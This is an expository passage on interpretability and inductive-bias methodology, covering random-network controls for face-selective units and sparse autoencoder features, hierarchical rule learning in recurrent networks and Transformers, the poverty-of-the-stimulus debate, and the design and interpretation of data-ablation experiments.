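In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues looked for face-selective units in untrained copies of AlexNet. They counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, giving 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to other objects (p < 0.001). Chance alone would produce about 22 at that threshold.

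The units also preferred faces from other collections, and they responded less to faces with scrambled parts. Some of that drop is expected, because Baek and colleagues selected the units for their response to intact faces.

The network also had units selective for other objects. Among the units that the researchers examined more closely, 465 responded most to faces, 772 to horns and 7 to hands. In a larger test, they found selective units for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet categories. Categories whose images produced similar activity in the network tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59). This suggests that the selectivity for faces is real but easy to produce, because faces look alike and a random filter that happens to respond to one will respond to many others.

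Training on images without recognizable faces reduced the number of face-selective units from 4,267 to 2,452. With faces added to the training images, the count was 3,585, and the remaining units were more selective than before training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random Transformers

Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then was scored on how well it could use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in smaller models.

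The control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores fell almost to chance. The features in random networks therefore depend on token identity, which random weights pass on from layer to layer.

In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant objected that many features in random networks are active on a single token. Such a feature is easy to describe, for example as "active on the word 'file'", and the description is easy to check. Another comment cites a 2023 test by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers could make little sense of the features not tied to one token.

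Heap and colleagues' own data support this objection. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed active on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one.

Other tests do separate trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a random GPT-2 could get good descriptions, but training the autoencoder with another seed did not produce the same features again. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in small groups of activation dimensions, without an autoencoder. An open-ended search in random versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters produced one candidate in 600 attempts, and its tokens ("widely", "itched", "installed") had nothing in common.

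The usual scores are also weak outside random networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, training could still move each feature's direction, as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at or above 0.8. That left up to 36% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) free to fit the data.

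*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with what the same method returns on a randomized network. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Resetting every weight tests whether the architecture alone produces the finding, while resetting only one block of layers tests whether that block contributes to it. After a retraining experiment, another useful comparison is a network that keeps the trained word vectors but has everything else randomized, because the vectors may already contain the feature. Heap and colleagues did this in one condition.

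### Do networks prefer hierarchical rules?

The longest debate about inductive bias during training concerns the question-forming task that Qin and colleagues used. The correct rule is *hierarchical*, because it depends on sentence structure, and the simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, is *linear*. The rule a network follows on new questions shows its bias.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. They varied the type of network and how it attended to the statement, and trained each design with 100 different seeds. The table gives the median share of revealing questions that began with the right auxiliary. It omits the simple network without attention, which failed even on familiar sentences. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

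| Network | No attention | Attention based on position | Attention based on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | – | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Without a limit, a network can count positions more easily, which may favor the linear rule. When McCoy and colleagues added the limit to the LSTM with position-based attention, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. We can learn much more about the source of a bias by changing one component than by swapping whole architectures.

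But the GRU's 78% did not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. In a second task, the networks had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. Every network that read words in sequence made the verb agree with the nearest noun, giving "swim", at least 95% of the time. Only a network that was given each sentence's correct grammatical tree, and processed the words in the order set by the tree, followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks (99% and 94%).

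McCoy and colleagues also found an example of leakage that looks like generalization. They trained GRUs on both tasks at once, using questions that clearly supported the hierarchical rule. After they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, accuracy on the tense task was 99%, compared with 4% for training on that task alone. The networks seemed to have carried the idea of hierarchy from one task to the other, but the question data also included sentences to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly show a verb agreeing with the more distant noun.

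*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that Transformers also followed the linear rule, and attributes their success on grammar tests to their training data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* by changing the training objective. Earlier networks had been scored during training only on the question they produced. When Ahuja and colleagues trained Transformers to predict every token, including those of the original statement, the models got about 76% of the revealing questions right on average. For each of the other objectives, they trained five networks of the same size from different random seeds, and none fully learned the hierarchical rule. A GRU trained to predict every token also learned the rule.

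This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that the copied statements determine which rule a model learns. Learning a statement's structure helps a network predict the statement word by word, but a network that only has to reproduce a statement it has already read can copy the words without analyzing them.

Variety mattered as well. On a simple agreement task, Transformers trained on 120 types of sentence followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly, while those trained on 12 types showed no preference. To explain this, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars by

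p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) p(G)

where p(D | G) measures how well grammar G fits the data D, and p(G) is higher for simpler grammars. With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar had a log score of −1,006 and the linear one −1,235. With 12 types, both lost to a crude grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other (−203 and −220 against −172). The theory predicts both outcomes, but two datasets are not much of a test.

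### Is children's input too poor?

Children rarely hear questions like "Can the boy who has talked read?", which distinguish the two rules, yet they all learn the hierarchical one. Noam Chomsky concluded that people must have an innate preference for rules based on structure. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Its opponents reply that other sentences may contain enough indirect evidence for a learner without that preference to learn the same rule.

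Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) tested this reply in *How poor is the stimulus?* They trained Transformers and LSTMs on 9.6 million words of speech to children, with ten seeds each. The models scored six versions of a question based on "The dog who has seen a boy did try". Only one version got the top score less often than the correct one, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The version that got the top score most often was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which starts with the first auxiliary in the statement. Yet the same models usually did well on other tests of grammar.

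These models also predicted every word, so Ahuja and colleagues' training objective isn't enough by itself. The training text probably made the difference. Sentences in speech to children average five words, which leaves little room for a clause inside the subject, whereas Ahuja and colleagues' artificial data contained many sentences with one.

The failure supports Chomsky's argument only for learners like these, trained on words alone. McCoy and colleagues point out that children also hear intonation and can see what people are talking about. Children may also be more inclined than networks to reuse a structure across different kinds of sentence. Some linguists think children hear a few of the decisive questions. The 9.6 million words are also only about a tenth of what a person hears while growing up.

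A success would be more informative than a failure. If a network with no built-in preference for hierarchy learned the rule from realistic input, that would refute the claim that no such learner could. Carefully controlled language models could thus constrain theories of innate grammar, as Millière argues they can, though the result would not show that children learn the rule in the same way. Ahuja and colleagues' success doesn't refute the claim, because their 100,000 artificial sentences are unlike the input a child gets.

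### When removing the evidence changes nothing

Sentences may be useful to a learner even if removing them has no effect. Suppose a feature needs about 1,000 examples of either kind A or kind B to form, and a corpus has 3,000 of A and 2,000 of B. Removing all the examples of one kind would still leave enough of the other for the feature to form.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| With A and B | 90% |
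| Without A | 90% |
| Without B | 90% |
| Without A and B | 50% |

Tested separately, A and B each have an effect of zero. Together they account for all 40 points above guessing. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B = 40 − 0 − 0 = 40

A positive value means the sources can replace each other. If the feature needed both, removing either one would cause a 40-point drop, and the interaction would be 40 − 40 − 40 = −40. Misra and Mahowald found a milder form of redundancy, in which removing phrases like "a few days" mattered mainly when the model also had no examples of "a beautiful five days".

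With ten suspected sources there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 5,120 training runs with five seeds each. A smaller design removes one source at a time from the full corpus, then removes all ten and restores one at a time. With the full corpus and the corpus without all ten, this takes 22 conditions and 110 runs. Restoring a source shows whether it is enough by itself to produce the feature, and removing one shows whether the rest of the corpus can replace it. The design would miss A and B if the feature needed C together with either of them, because removing sources one at a time would reveal only C and restoring them one at a time would reveal nothing.

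Choosing sentences by their influence on a trained model, as Dai and colleagues did, can help here because different kinds of sentences are then removed together, but it may still miss some substitutes.

### When the feature is missing

If a feature forms in the baseline but not on the altered corpus, the removed data were necessary under the researcher's training recipe, though another recipe might not need them. Ahuja and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shikhar Murty and others in which Transformers began to follow the hierarchical rule long after they had learned the training questions perfectly. An experiment that stopped at perfect training accuracy would have missed this change. Depth can matter too. When Ahuja and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer only on the questions, it learned the rule in three of five runs with different seeds.

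A network can also contain a rule that it doesn't yet follow. Ahuja and colleagues took a model that got 30% of the revealing questions right and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any other weights. Accuracy rose to 100% with one set of heads off. With a different set off, it fell to 0% but the model still formed familiar questions correctly, so it was following the linear rule.

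They had chosen the heads using 100 of the revealing questions, and such a search might create a rule rather than find one. But the same search failed on untrained networks, and it found no linear rule in a model trained with 10,000 extra examples that contradicted it. So the partly trained model probably contained both rules, and testing only its answers would have given a misleading picture of what had formed.

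### Architecture or data?

Readers may want to know how much of a feature comes from the architecture and how much from the data. In the invented example of "the keys to the cabinet", suppose the LSTM scores 54% after the second removal.

| | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| With the indirect evidence | 80% | 62% |
| Without it | 58% | 54% |

The best and worst results differ by 26 points. Starting from the LSTM without the evidence, switching to the Transformer adds 4 points, and restoring the evidence then adds 22. In the opposite order, restoring the evidence adds 8 points and switching to the Transformer adds 18. Neither order is more correct, so the architecture's share of the 26 points has no single value. Averaging the two orders would hide the main finding, that the evidence helps the Transformer more than the LSTM.

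Real interactions can be stronger. In McCoy and colleagues' first task, switching from position-based to content-based attention raised the simple network's score by 21 points and lowered the GRU's by 61, so the average change, a fall of 20 points, describes neither network.

The question does have an answer when it concerns a specific difference between two conditions. Henderson and Serences' networks favored different angles because their photographs had different orientations. The difference therefore came from the data, even though a network must also be able to detect angles. Likewise, when McCoy and colleagues added questions that clearly supported one rule or the other, networks with and without built-in trees both learned the supported rule. The architecture made a large difference only when the data left the choice open.

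Some causes can't be classed simply as architecture or data. The training objective that changed Ahuja and colleagues' results is neither. The trees in McCoy and colleagues' most successful network are arguably both, since they determine how the network combines words and also supply information about each sentence. When the researchers kept the tree-based design but replaced the correct trees with uniform ones that ignored grammar, the network's scores on the two tasks fell to 5% and 7%.
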